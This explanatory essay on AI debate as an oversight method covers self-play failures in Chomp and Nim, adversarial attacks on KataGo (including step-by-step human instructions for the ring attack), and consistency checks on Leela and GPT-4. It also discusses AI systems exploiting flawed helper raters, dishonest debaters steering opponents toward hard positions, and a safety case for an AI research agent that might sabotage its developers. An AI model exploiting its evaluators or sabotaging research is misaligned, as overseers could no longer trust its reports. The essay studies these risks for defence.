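On the 10 by 11 board, a program that had lost its advantage on the first move made no errors in 60 games once it was given the labels. The network could therefore represent winning play from the opening, but ordinary self-play had failed to find it. The same program still chose a wrong move in six of 35 random positions, so it was nearly a champion but not an expert. The random samples contain only 34 to 56 positions each, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

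In Connect Four, training on labels delayed the first mismatch from about the second move to about the sixth, but every game still had at least one. Kong, Ram and Yu suggest that Connect Four is harder to learn from labels than Chomp because several moves often look reasonable and their consequences appear much later. In Chomp, a correct move often removes a large part of the board and leaves a simpler game.

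Developers could not use this remedy directly in debate. They could add questions with known answers to the training, but those answers do not specify which statement a debater should make at each turn. Identifying the right statements would require something like a solver for the debate itself.

### Nim and parity

Chomp on rectangular boards has no known simple strategy, so a program could fail there because the game is hard. Nim has a very simple one, which is to leave an even number of ones in every column of the binary pile sizes. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) gives an example that starts with piles of 3, 5 and 6, where the opponent removes one token from the pile of 5.

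| Pile | Before | After the opponent's move | After the winning reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 = 011 | 3 = 011 | 2 = 010 |
| Second | 5 = 101 | 4 = 100 | 4 = 100 |
| Third | 6 = 110 | 6 = 110 | 6 = 110 |
| Columns with an odd number of ones | none | the last | none |

The only winning reply is to reduce the pile of 3 to 2, which makes the last column even again.

Parity, which is whether a count is odd or even, is unusually hard to learn from examples because changing any single digit reverses it. Someone who can see most of a chessboard can usually make a decent guess about who is ahead, but Zhou and Riis point out that in nim, covering even a small part of the position can make the rest useless for predicting the winner. A network cannot learn the rule by refining a rough version, because a rule that ignores some of the piles may do no better than chance.

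The prime-counting debate has a milder form of this problem, because a good estimate is easy to make but may not reveal which half of Alice's count is wrong.

Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on nim boards whose piles start at 1, 3, 5 and so on. They tested how often the network could tell a winning position from a losing one. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Piles | Possible positions | Accuracy of the value estimate |
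|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% |

With seven piles, the policy network also chose winning moves hardly more often than a random player. These games are tiny compared with chess.

Search did not reliably make up for the network's errors. In one position with piles of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move takes seven tokens from the largest pile, but the policy gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight. In more than four million simulations, the search tried the winning move about nine times. In a six-pile position where the policy was less confident in its mistakes, the search settled on the winning move by 65,536 simulations. On the seven-pile starting board, the policy was nearly uniform and the value estimates were close to zero for every move, so the search had almost nothing to guide it and found none of the winning moves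 after four million simulations.

### Is the network to blame for nim?

Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments with five piles to find the cause. First, they replaced the neural networks with lookup tables with one entry per position, without changing the rest of the training. The tables reached about 80% accuracy at choosing moves, roughly twice that of the policy network. They did about as well as the value network at telling won positions from lost ones. Second, they changed the rules so that each player owns certain piles and may take tokens only from those. Parity no longer matters in this version, and the best strategy is to take one token at a time. The networks learned this strategy within ten rounds of training.

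The lookup tables are good evidence that the policy network caused part of the problem, but they still gave wrong moves in about a fifth of positions, so the training process was also imperfect. The second experiment is weaker evidence because "always take one token" is about as simple as a strategy can be, so the result doesn't show that parity is harder than other rules of similar complexity. Zhou and Riis also used one fairly small network design, which reads the piles in order although their order does not matter. They write that they did not set out to prove that AlphaZero-style programs can never master nim.

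Riis proves a limit for networks that have a fixed number of layers and in which only a limited number of inputs can switch on each artificial neuron, however large the board is. These networks can be translated into circuits that mathematicians already know can compute parity on inputs of every length only if their size grows faster than any polynomial.

This result connects to nim through positions with one pile of two tokens and many other places that hold either one token or none. The only winning move is to take both tokens from the pile of two if the number of single tokens is even, or one of them if it is odd. A network that always finds the winning move has therefore computed the parity of the number of single tokens.

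Ordinary networks need not obey this restriction. A neuron that switches on when more than half its inputs are active falls outside the class, and a few layers of such neurons can compute parity. The theorem therefore does not explain why Zhou and Riis's networks failed on seven piles. It is mainly useful for suggesting what extra information or computing time might help.

### Ways around the parity problem

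One option is to also show the network the previous position. If a player has just made every column even, the opponent's move changes a single pile, and the player only has to make a matching change in another. In the example with piles of 3, 5 and 6, the opponent's move from 5 to 4 changes only the last binary digit, and so does the reply from 3 to 2. The network can work out which digits to change from the opponent's pile alone.

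Riis tested this with 20 piles of up to 15 tokens and a million examples labelled with all the winning moves. A network that saw only the current position chose a winning move about 8% of the time. A network that also saw the previous position first stalled at about 54%, with nearly all its errors in the lowest binary digit, but eventually reached 99.99%. These figures come from a single training run.

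The method keeps an advantage that the player already has, but it cannot find a winning first move on an unfamiliar board. The paper describes two other methods that can. One plays out the position several times under different simple rules and combines the results. The other reads the piles one at a time and tracks which columns are odd. Each step is easy, and the number of steps grows with the number of piles.

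Reading the piles in sequence is an older idea. In 2017 the mathematician Harvey Friedman challenged AI researchers to build a system that discovers perfect nim play without being given the strategy. According to Riis, the AI researcher John Schulman proposed a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one input to the next, and reported early experiments in which one learned from labelled examples. Riis describes how a network could do this exactly but does not train one.

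All these results rely on labels or hand-designed components, and Riis warns against taking them as proof that self-play would discover the rule. When Kong, Ram and Yu gave their Chomp programs the last three positions, the programs matched the solver on 48% of moves on the 9 by 10 board and 46% on the 10 by 11 board, no better than before. They explain that a move in Chomp can remove a large block of squares and change many later options, so comparing two positions does not reveal a simple change to copy.

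### Network, data or training signal

The causes of failure seem to differ between games. In Riis's nim experiment, the network given one position as input failed even with a million perfectly labelled examples, so the problem was what it could learn from that input, not noisy feedback from self-play. On the 10 by 11 Chomp board, the same network that failed under self-play succeeded when it was given labels, so the problem was either the feedback or the positions it had trained on.

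How complicated a rule looks also doesn't reliably predict whether self-play will find it. After the first move, square Chomp is nim with two equal piles, and the program learned to play it. Comparing two piles is much easier than combining seven, even though the same rule covers both. Hex has no known simple strategy for large boards, yet self-play matched perfect opponents on boards up to 9 by 9. Programs seem to do well when partial knowledge of a position improves their choices, because self-play can then reward small steps towards the right strategy.

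An opponent's mistakes can produce poor feedback. Training uses the final result, so it records a lost position as a win if the opponent later makes a mistake and loses. In the Connect Four games of Kong, Ram and Yu, this happened in 14% of positions that the solver rated as lost. Players can improve even when such errors become more common. Adding solver labels improved play in both Connect Four and 9 by 10 Chomp, although the error rate rose from 14% to 17% in Connect Four and from 3% to 14% in Chomp.

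Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, ranked Connect Four positions by how often they appeared in self-play and compared the networks' value estimates with a solver's. The estimates got worse as positions became rarer. Common positions are mostly early ones, which take a conventional solver the longest to work out, so the networks were more accurate in familiar positions that are hard to calculate than in easier ones they had rarely seen. Kong, Ram and Yu's programs, when trained without solver labels, also matched the solver more often in positions from their own games than in random positions.

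Larger networks usually reduced these errors, but not in every game. In checkers and in Oware, a close relative of awari, Neumann and Gros found that playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Both games remove pieces until few are left, so the same simple endings recur often in the training data. In Oware, the largest networks became more accurate in these endings and less accurate in the opening. They learned the early positions at first, then got worse at them late in training.

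Neumann and Gros suggest that the decline may occur because the correct result of a nearly finished game hardly changes during training, while the results recorded for opening positions shift as the players improve. This difference may cause the network to lose what it had learned. They have not confirmed this mechanism, and removing all the late positions from training did not solve the problem. Oware networks trained with other settings became stronger, so the decline was not a sign that the networks had reached perfect play.

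## Errors found without a perfect reference

Tablebases and endgame solvers cover only a small share of the positions in chess and Go, and nothing like them exists for debate. Researchers can still show that a player falls short of optimal play, either by training an opponent to beat that particular player or by finding judgments by the player that cannot all be correct.

### Exploitability and approximate equilibrium

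Suppose two players meet many times and take each side equally often. Let u(σ, π) be the average score of player σ against player π, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. A perfect player scores at least ½ against anyone. The exploitability of π is how much the best possible opponent would score above that level:

E(π) = (the largest value of u(σ, π), over all opponents σ) − ½.

Exploitability is 0 for a perfect player and ½ for a player that some opponent beats every time.

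Two players are in an approximate equilibrium with tolerance ε if neither could raise its average score by more than ε by changing only its own strategy. The equilibrium is exact when ε = 0. A player that faces a copy of itself scores ½ on average, so either side could gain at most E(π) by changing its strategy. Self-play has therefore reached an approximate equilibrium with tolerance ε exactly when E(π) is at most ε.

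A high win rate against ordinary opponents puts no limit on either quantity. A player might win every game except those in which one unusual kind of position arises, and always lose those. If ordinary opponents reach such a position in one game in a thousand, the player wins 99.9% of its games against them. But an opponent who knows how to bring the position about wins every time. Exploitability depends on the opponent who does best against the player, not on the average opponent, so here it is ½, the highest possible.

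Nobody can try every possible opponent in a game as large as Go, so experiments give only a lower bound on a player's exploitability. If an adversary (an opponent trained to beat one particular player) wins 97% of its games, the player's exploitability is at least 0.47. An adversary's failure to win is only weak evidence that the player is robust, because a different adversary might succeed. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), for example, six defended agents each faced 432 attackers that differed only in their training settings, and settings that worked well against one defence often failed against the others. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method that doesn't train an opponent and instead searches directly for situations in which a fixed player does badly.

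### An adversary for KataGo

KataGo, the Go program that made errors in the endgame tests, was also the target of the best-known attack of this kind. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries against a frozen copy of it. The adversaries could query KataGo's network to see how it would play in any position, but they could not see its weights.

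The training resembled self-play, with three changes. The adversary played only against KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a self-play program uses its own network for both players. It also started against early versions of KataGo, because an untrained network would lose every game to a strong opponent. As it began to win, it moved on to stronger versions, and then KataGo was given longer searches.

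The first adversary exploited a flaw in how KataGo ended games. It secured one corner and left a few stones scattered in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the computer scoring rules, KataGo got no points for the area that contained those stones. This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

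They trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% as much computation as it took to train KataGo. This adversary found a more serious weakness, which the unpatched program also had.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

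Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary used 600 visits throughout, and more visits did not help it.

The adversary that beats KataGo loses to amateurs, even though KataGo beats the best professionals, who would easily beat those amateurs. Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for such a cycle. An opponent that was simply stronger than KataGo would also have proved it imperfect, but would not have revealed a specific weakness.

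People can use the same weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone, so the bot almost certainly began in a won position. If so, it made at least one value-changing error, and we can tell this without a solver.

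Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are stronger than any human. Wang and colleagues also report that another team trained an opponent against a copy of AlphaZero. That opponent won 90% of its games when the copy played without search and 65% when the copy used 800 visits.

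### The ring on the board

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online guide to the attack, explains how a person can carry it out:

1. Build a small group of stones inside an area that KataGo controls.
2. Let KataGo surround it. The surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
3. Loosely surround the ring from the outside, so that it cannot connect to KataGo's other stones.
4. Fill the empty points next to the ring one by one. KataGo usually plays elsewhere because it rates the ring as safe.
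5. Fill the last point and capture the whole ring.

For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture, when KataGo can no longer save the stones.

David Wu, who created KataGo, offers an explanation in the comments on the guide. A group's liberties are the empty points next to it, and a group with many liberties is hard to capture. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, the network has to pass partial totals from stone to stone over many layers. This works on a line or a branching shape, but on a ring a total can travel all the way round and be added to itself, so the network might count twelve liberties when there are only six.

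To count correctly, the network would have to track which stones it had already included. Wu estimates that large rings matter in fewer than 0.1% of normal games, too few for training to favor the more complicated method. He was more than 70% confident in the general explanation. His best evidence is that KataGo's evaluation becomes correct when he edits a position to break the ring, even if the inner group is still surrounded.

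KataGo therefore resembles the imaginary player that loses only one game in a thousand. It had little practice with the position because the position rarely came up in self-play, and its ordinary results did not reveal the weakness.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its self-play training so that 0.08% of games started from positions with a ring already on the board. By May 2023, the program beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack's website. But the adversary began winning again, with a slightly different ring, when Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new network.

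In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. The table gives the win rates of the new adversaries, with the undefended network for comparison.

| Version of KataGo | Adversary's win rate, 4,096 visits | Win rate against a longer search | Adversary's training computation, relative to KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) | 10% |
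| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 47% | 17.5% (100,000 visits) | 13% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) | 13% |
| May 2024, trained on ring positions | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% (65,536 visits) | 26% |

The first row gives 10% rather than Wang and colleagues' 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. Each figure comes from the best adversary found so far, so the rows do not show that KataGo became easier to beat between 2023 and 2024. The attackers may simply have had more success with the later networks.

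Another adversary beat the December 2023 network without a ring. It set up a position in which KataGo needlessly let it capture two stones, expecting to take one back. The superko rule forbade the recapture, and a seemingly lost group of the adversary's stones survived. This "gift attack" won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but worked less well against longer searches. The drop fits a suggestion in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of these experiments, that the disaster is just too many moves ahead for the network to detect.

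In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. Even with a small search, the final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to adversaries from earlier rounds, but the last adversary still beat it, again with a ring. People find the rings from different rounds almost the same and equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo learned about one kind did not carry over reliably to the next.

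They then tested the defended program against a new adversary that had played no part in the nine rounds. Training this adversary took 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. So the defence made attacks with little computation much harder against a program with a reasonable amount of search. It also made the program weaker in ordinary play, since the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the defended version.

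The third defence tested Wu's explanation. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can combine information from distant points directly. An adversary still beat it with a ring in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. The adversary had used more than four times as much training computation as its target. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore strange positions. Wu's point about the rarity of rings would apply to either type of network. Tseng and colleagues also report that a hybrid design from *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) was more robust to ring positions but still vulnerable.

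One proposed standard does not depend on perfect play. A program is "human-robust" if letting a person of ordinary skill make its next few decisions, at any point in the game, would never improve its result. None of the defended programs met this standard. An amateur facing the rings would capture the small inner group first.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable attack on the KataGo networks of 2025 or 2026, and the newer evidence is informal. In August 2026 Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles, said in a livestream that people can still beat the best Go programs by playing chaotic, apparently foolish moves, even after giving the program nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), which reported the remarks, does not specify which versions he meant.

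A more publicised result from July 2026 is weaker evidence of error. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat KataGo two games to one. But Shin received a two-stone handicap, and now財經's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) puts his chance of winning at the start of the deciding game at 99%. If KataGo began that game in a lost position, it could have lost without making any value-changing error.

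### Contradictory evaluations

The second method needs no opponent. If two positions must have the same game value and a program rates them differently, at least one rating is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, write the general rule as

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

Here the x's are inputs and f gives the program's answers. P is a relation between the inputs that a person can verify, and Q is the relation that must then hold between the correct answers. If P holds but the program's answers violate Q in even one case, at least one of those answers is wrong.

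They applied four such checks to Leela Chess Zero, the chess program from the tablebase studies:

- **Board transformations.** Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board does not change the value.
- **Position mirroring.** Swapping the two players' positions, along with the turn to move, does not change the value for the player to move.
- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it.
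- **Recommended moves.** The evaluation should stay about the same after the move that Leela itself considers best.

Leela rated each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win) after searching 400 nodes. The first check used randomly arranged positions without pawns, and the other checks used positions from a database of chess games. The table shows how often two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

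| Check | Positions | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

If two ratings differ by 0.5, at least one is off by 0.25 or more. Large contradictions were rare, and the highest rates came from positions that rarely occur between strong players. But some were serious. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could force checkmate.

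That rook move was a blunder, but most contradictions do not prove that Leela would play badly. A program can misjudge a position and still pick the right move, as long as it ranks the moves correctly. So the failure rates in the table cannot be compared with the rates of value-changing errors from the tablebase studies.

Searching eight times as many nodes cut failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined positions to find larger contradictions. With 1,600 nodes per evaluation, differences above 0.5 appeared in 0.05% of random positions and in 0.2% to 0.5% of the positions the algorithm found. As with KataGo, the worst errors looked rarer in random testing than in a deliberate search. Stockfish, which searches differently, also failed each type of check in some positions.

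Passing all four checks does not show that a program's evaluations are correct, because a program that rated every position as a draw would also pass. By default, KataGo averages its policy over rotations and reflections of the board, which removes one source of contradictions, but the ring attack still works against it.

### Checks that debate could use

Developers could apply both methods to debate. They could freeze a trained debater and train a new opponent against it. If the new opponent won 80% of their debates, the frozen debater's exploitability would be at least 0.3. Developers could calculate this without knowing which answers were correct. But the win rate would not show whether the opponent had exploited the debater or the judge, since the judge decides who wins.

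Consistency checks also work on language models. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, to forecast events whose outcomes nobody yet knew. They counted an inconsistency score above 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a strong violation.

| Check | Strong violations by GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| An event and its opposite should have probabilities that add up to 1 | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question should not change the answer | 12.5% |
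| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, should do so over time | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities should obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% |

When GPT-4 was told to consider each question together with its opposite, violations of the first rule fell to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose to 17.3%. The samples are small, with 104 questions for rewording, so the rise may be due to chance. Still, there was no sign that reducing one kind of inconsistency reduced the others. Newer models may do much better on these questions. *TsuGO* (2026) sets out a similar test for current models, using Go problems that are rotated, reflected and recoloured without changing the correct answers.

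In a debate, developers could reword the question, swap the order of the speakers, or ask a debater to estimate its chance of winning before and after its own best statement. A large drop in the estimate would resemble Leela's rook move. But a debater that defended the same false answer every time, with the same confidence, would pass all of these checks.

### What the attacks mean for training with AI feedback

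FAR AI, the research institute where several of the Go researchers worked, sees a similar risk in AI training. Many proposals for training AI systems use a helper system to rate the main system's work. If the helper has a weakness like KataGo's, the main system can earn a higher rating by exploiting it than by doing the task well. FAR AI's research agenda, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), considers a weakness in the helper more dangerous than one in a main system that already has the right goals, because that main system might be able to repair itself. FAR AI is most interested in training methods that still work when the helper has flaws, because few researchers are working on them and progress seems plausible.

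In an online discussion of the Go attacks, one critic replied that ordinary training with human feedback already tolerates such flaws. The helper only has to judge correctly the outputs that the main system currently produces. If the main system starts producing bad outputs that the helper rates highly, people rate those outputs, the helper learns from their ratings, and training continues. On this view, weaknesses mainly reduce sample efficiency, so training needs more human ratings to reach the same quality. The critic expected a similar argument to hold for debate.

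A member of the attack team largely accepted this reply for ordinary human feedback. At worst, the main system would move from one exploit to the next and be useless, which is probably not very dangerous. But the extra work could be large, perhaps growing exponentially with the difficulty of the task, where a robust helper would need only a linear increase. The researcher also argued that the reply fails when the outputs are too complex for people to judge, because people then cannot correct them. One possible answer is to train the helper to say "I don't know" in suspicious cases and then settle them with a method such as debate, but recognising such cases reliably is an unsolved problem.

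The Go experiments give each side some support. Training against a known attack was effective and took little computation, and some new attacks became harder to find, as the critic would expect. But nine rounds did not cover all the possible rings, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

Errors are also easier to correct in Go than in debate. KataGo can learn from a game in which it loses a ring, because the final score records the loss correctly. But when a dishonest debater fools the judge, the verdict rewards the false argument, and further training makes that argument more common until the honest debater finds a refutation. Practicing against a copy of itself may not be enough for the honest debater to find one. KataGo had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days, mostly against itself, without learning to defend its rings, and Wang and colleagues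 needed about 2,200 GPU-days to train an adversary that captured them.

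## From errors per move to wrong debate verdicts

When the honest debater makes a value-changing error, the dishonest debater may then make one too. In the last of the annotated awari games, Marvin spoiled a won position three times and still won. The share of wrong verdicts therefore depends on both debaters' error rates and on the length of the debate. A simple model can illustrate how, but it can't forecast that share, because nobody can compute the game value of a real debate and so nobody has measured these error rates for debaters.

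### A model with two error rates

Suppose the honest debater starts in a winning position and the game has no draws. In each round, the honest debater makes a statement and the dishonest debater replies. A debater who is winning when its turn comes throws the win away with probability h if it is the honest one and d if it is the dishonest one. A debater who is losing can't change who is winning on its own turn. After n rounds, the judge picks whichever side is winning.

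Let wₖ be the probability that the honest debater is winning after k rounds, so w₀ = 1. In the next round, the honest debater keeps a win with probability 1 − h, so after its statement it is winning with probability (1 − h)wₖ. Otherwise the dishonest debater is winning, and its reply hands the win back with probability d. Together this gives

wₖ₊₁ = (1 − h)wₖ + d[1 − (1 − h)wₖ] = d + (1 − h)(1 − d)wₖ.

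One value, w*, stays the same from round to round. Setting wₖ₊₁ = wₖ = w* and solving gives

w* = d / (h + d − hd).

Each round multiplies the distance from w* by (1 − h)(1 − d). That distance is 1 − w* at the start, so after n rounds

wₙ = w* + (1 − w*)[(1 − h)(1 − d)]ⁿ.

As a debate gets longer, the chance of a correct verdict approaches w*. The rest of the formula is the benefit of starting ahead, which shrinks each round.

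### Verdicts at measured error rates

The first row of the table uses the error rate that Haque and colleagues measured for Leela with 400 simulations, and the next two use rates that Husna and Müller measured for KataGo with 100 visits. The last three rows use invented rates. The longer debate has 200 rounds, like the prime-counting debate for 200-bit numbers.

| Source of the error rates | h | d | Correct verdicts, 10 rounds | Correct verdicts, 200 rounds |
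|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, queen against queen | 0.0000175 | 0.0000175 | 99.98% | 99.7% |
| KataGo, perfect-game positions | 0.017 | 0.017 | 86% | 50% |
| KataGo, original problems | 0.264 | 0.264 | 58% | 58% |
| Invented, honest side weaker | 0.1 | 0.01 | 38% | 9% |
| Invented, equal sides | 0.055 | 0.055 | 67% | 51% |
| Invented, honest side stronger | 0.01 | 0.1 | 94% | 92% |

The two KataGo rows describe the same network with the same amount of search, yet over ten rounds the verdict is correct 86% of the time on one set of positions and 58% on the other. The three invented rows have the same average error rate, 5.5%, but their rates of correct verdicts range from 38% to 94%. The kind of position and the gap between the two sides affect the verdict more than the debaters' average strength does.

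The results are similar for human chess players. With the error rates that Anderson and colleagues fitted, the model gives the correct result after ten rounds 78% of the time for two amateurs in fairly safe positions, where they err on 3% of moves, and 61% of the time for two top players in dangerous positions, where they err on 8%.

All these percentages are rough. The chess rate includes wins that became draws, which the model does not include, and covers only positions where a mistake was possible. KataGo's rate on the perfect-game positions counts some moves that lost points without changing the winner.

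### Errors that repeat

In the model, each error is a new random event. KataGo's matches against the exact solver loosely test this assumption. A perfect opponent has d = 0, so with an error rate of 1.7%, the model predicts that KataGo keeps its win through n choices with probability 0.983ⁿ. KataGo kept its win in 90.8% of games from the perfect-game positions, which matches the prediction if each game contained five or six choices of average difficulty. That number is plausible, but the real positions became easier as each game went on.

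Programs also repeat their mistakes. In problem C.3, KataGo never chose the winning move, however long it searched. Zhou and Riis report a chess position in which Leela's policy preferred the wrong move and its search had not found the winning line after more than a million nodes.

Repeated mistakes limit what developers could gain by holding the same debate several times and taking the majority verdict. If errors were independent, holding five debates would raise accuracy from 86% to 98%, or from 58% to 65%. It would lower accuracy from 38% to 28%, because the majority would usually favor the wrong side. If the debaters made the same mistake every time, five debates would be no more accurate than one.

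Errors may also cluster on certain questions. Suppose neither debater errs on nine tenths of the questions, and both err on 17% of moves on the rest. The average error rate is again 1.7%, but verdicts after ten rounds are correct 96% of the time, up from 86%. All the wrong verdicts fall on the hard tenth, where only 56% are correct. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this. For the same reason, Li and colleagues distinguish debate protocols that work on average over many questions from those with a guarantee for every individual question.

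### Steering towards hard positions

In the model, the dishonest debater cannot influence h. But a losing debater cannot make its position worse, so it can choose whichever reply is hardest to answer. If both debaters err once in 1,000 moves, the honest debater wins a ten-round debate 99% of the time. That falls to about 50% if the dishonest debater can create one position in which the honest debater errs half the time.

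KataGo's adversary did this with rings, which were rare in ordinary games. So developers would have to measure h against opponents trained to look for hard positions, because ordinary debates could give a rate that is far too low.

Irving and colleagues suggest changing the payoff to discourage the losing side from gambling. The judge would give one debater a score between −1 and 1, and the other would get the opposite score. Suppose a debater is heading for a narrow loss of −0.2, and a misleading argument would give it a 20% chance of scoring 0.2 and an 80% chance of scoring −0.6. The gamble is worth taking if only winning counts, but it lowers the debater's expected score from −0.2 to −0.44. However, the judge must then decide the margin of victory, which is harder than picking a winner. The change also wouldn't discourage a dishonest debater from seeking a hard position that improves its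 average score.

### Choosing a side

The model assumes that one debater defends the correct answer and the other defends a false one. But in the proposed game, both debaters choose their answers, and if both choose the correct one, the judge cannot pick a false one. Suppose one debater gives a false answer on 5% of questions, both are correct on the rest, and the judge gets 86% of the disagreements right. The false answer then wins on only 0.7% of all questions.

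How often debaters choose false answers depends on how often those answers win. Suppose any debater errs at rate h when defending the truth and at rate d when defending a false answer. If the truth wins 86% of disagreements, a debater does better by being honest, whatever its opponent does. If the truth wins only 38%, a debater who lies against an honest opponent wins 62% of the time, and training will push both debaters towards lying.

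In a long debate, the truth wins more than half the time only if d is greater than h/(1 + h). When errors are rare, this is almost the same as h, so people who defend false answers must make errors at least about as often as people who defend true ones. This condition puts a number on the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In a short debate, the required d is lower because the honest debater starts ahead.

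### Matched strength

Irving and colleagues propose using the same network weights for both debaters to keep them about equally strong. They also suggest letting each debater see the activations (the numbers the network computes) from its opponent's earlier turns. They expect this to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute."

Using the same weights gives both debaters the same abilities, but it does not make h equal to d, because finding the flaw in an argument may be harder than inventing a flawed one. Equal error rates are not enough either, since both KataGo rows in the table have them and still end up near 50% or 60% after 200 rounds. Two copies of one network also share blind spots, as copies of KataGo did with rings.

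The order of speaking can also favor one side. In the table, the dishonest debater speaks last, so the honest one sometimes wins because its opponent makes an error in the final reply. At KataGo's error rate on the original problems, having the honest debater speak last lowers the share of correct verdicts after ten rounds from 58% to 43%. At an error rate of 1.7%, the order makes almost no difference.

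Irving and colleagues list three ways to remove such an advantage. The debaters could speak at the same time, though this may be harder to learn. They could hold two debates with the order reversed, which doubles what the judge has to read. Or the judge could give the disadvantaged side extra points, as in Go, but this again requires a score and not just a winner.

### Admitting ignorance

Some questions will be too hard for the debaters or take more rounds to settle than the debate allows. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits this and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. In the vacation debate, Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob could defeat this claim by naming an advantage of Bali that no comparable advantage of Alaska offsets.

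Their more precise example is a debate of 100 moves about who wins a long game. Alice claims the game will last too long to settle in 100 moves. Bob then tries to win quickly while Alice tries to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, the question was answerable. Otherwise, Alice has justified her claim, provided both played well.

If debaters admitted ignorance on the hard tenth of questions in the earlier example, all their remaining answers would be correct, but they would have to identify the hard questions first. A debater as confident in its misjudgements as KataGo was about its rings would have no reason to admit ignorance.

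The argument about ignorance is also part of the debate, so debaters can make errors in it. A dishonest debater might win by pretending that an answerable question is unanswerable. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to say that nothing is certain. Developers would notice if debaters admitted ignorance too often, but they might not notice when a debater failed to admit ignorance if the opponent could not win by pointing this out.

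### How many errors are tolerable

The dishonest debater can win only if the honest one makes an error. The chance of a wrong verdict after n rounds is therefore at most n × h. This limit holds even if errors are not independent, as long as h is the honest debater's average error rate in the winning positions that arise. When errors are rare, the actual chance is close to this limit because the dishonest debater seldom makes a mistake that lets the honest one recover the win.

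To keep wrong verdicts below 1% in a ten-round debate, the honest debater can make at most about one error per 1,000 moves. In a 200-round debate, the limit is about one per 20,000. The strong Leela network with 400 simulations met both limits in four-piece chess endings, with one error in 29,000 positions. KataGo's error rate on the perfect-game positions was 17 times the limit for even the ten-round debate.

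The judge's errors add to the debaters' errors. If the judge picks the losing side 5% of the time, even debaters with Leela's error rate get the correct verdict only 95% of the time. Once the debaters are good enough, improving the judge helps more than improving the debaters further.

Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how much harm a single wrong answer can do. This question is central to Buhl and colleagues' safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

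### A safety case that allows for mistakes

Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection. It then sends the developers a report similar to a research paper, and they reset the datacentre. A separate copy of the agent answers the developers' questions but cannot run code.

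The argument has four parts:

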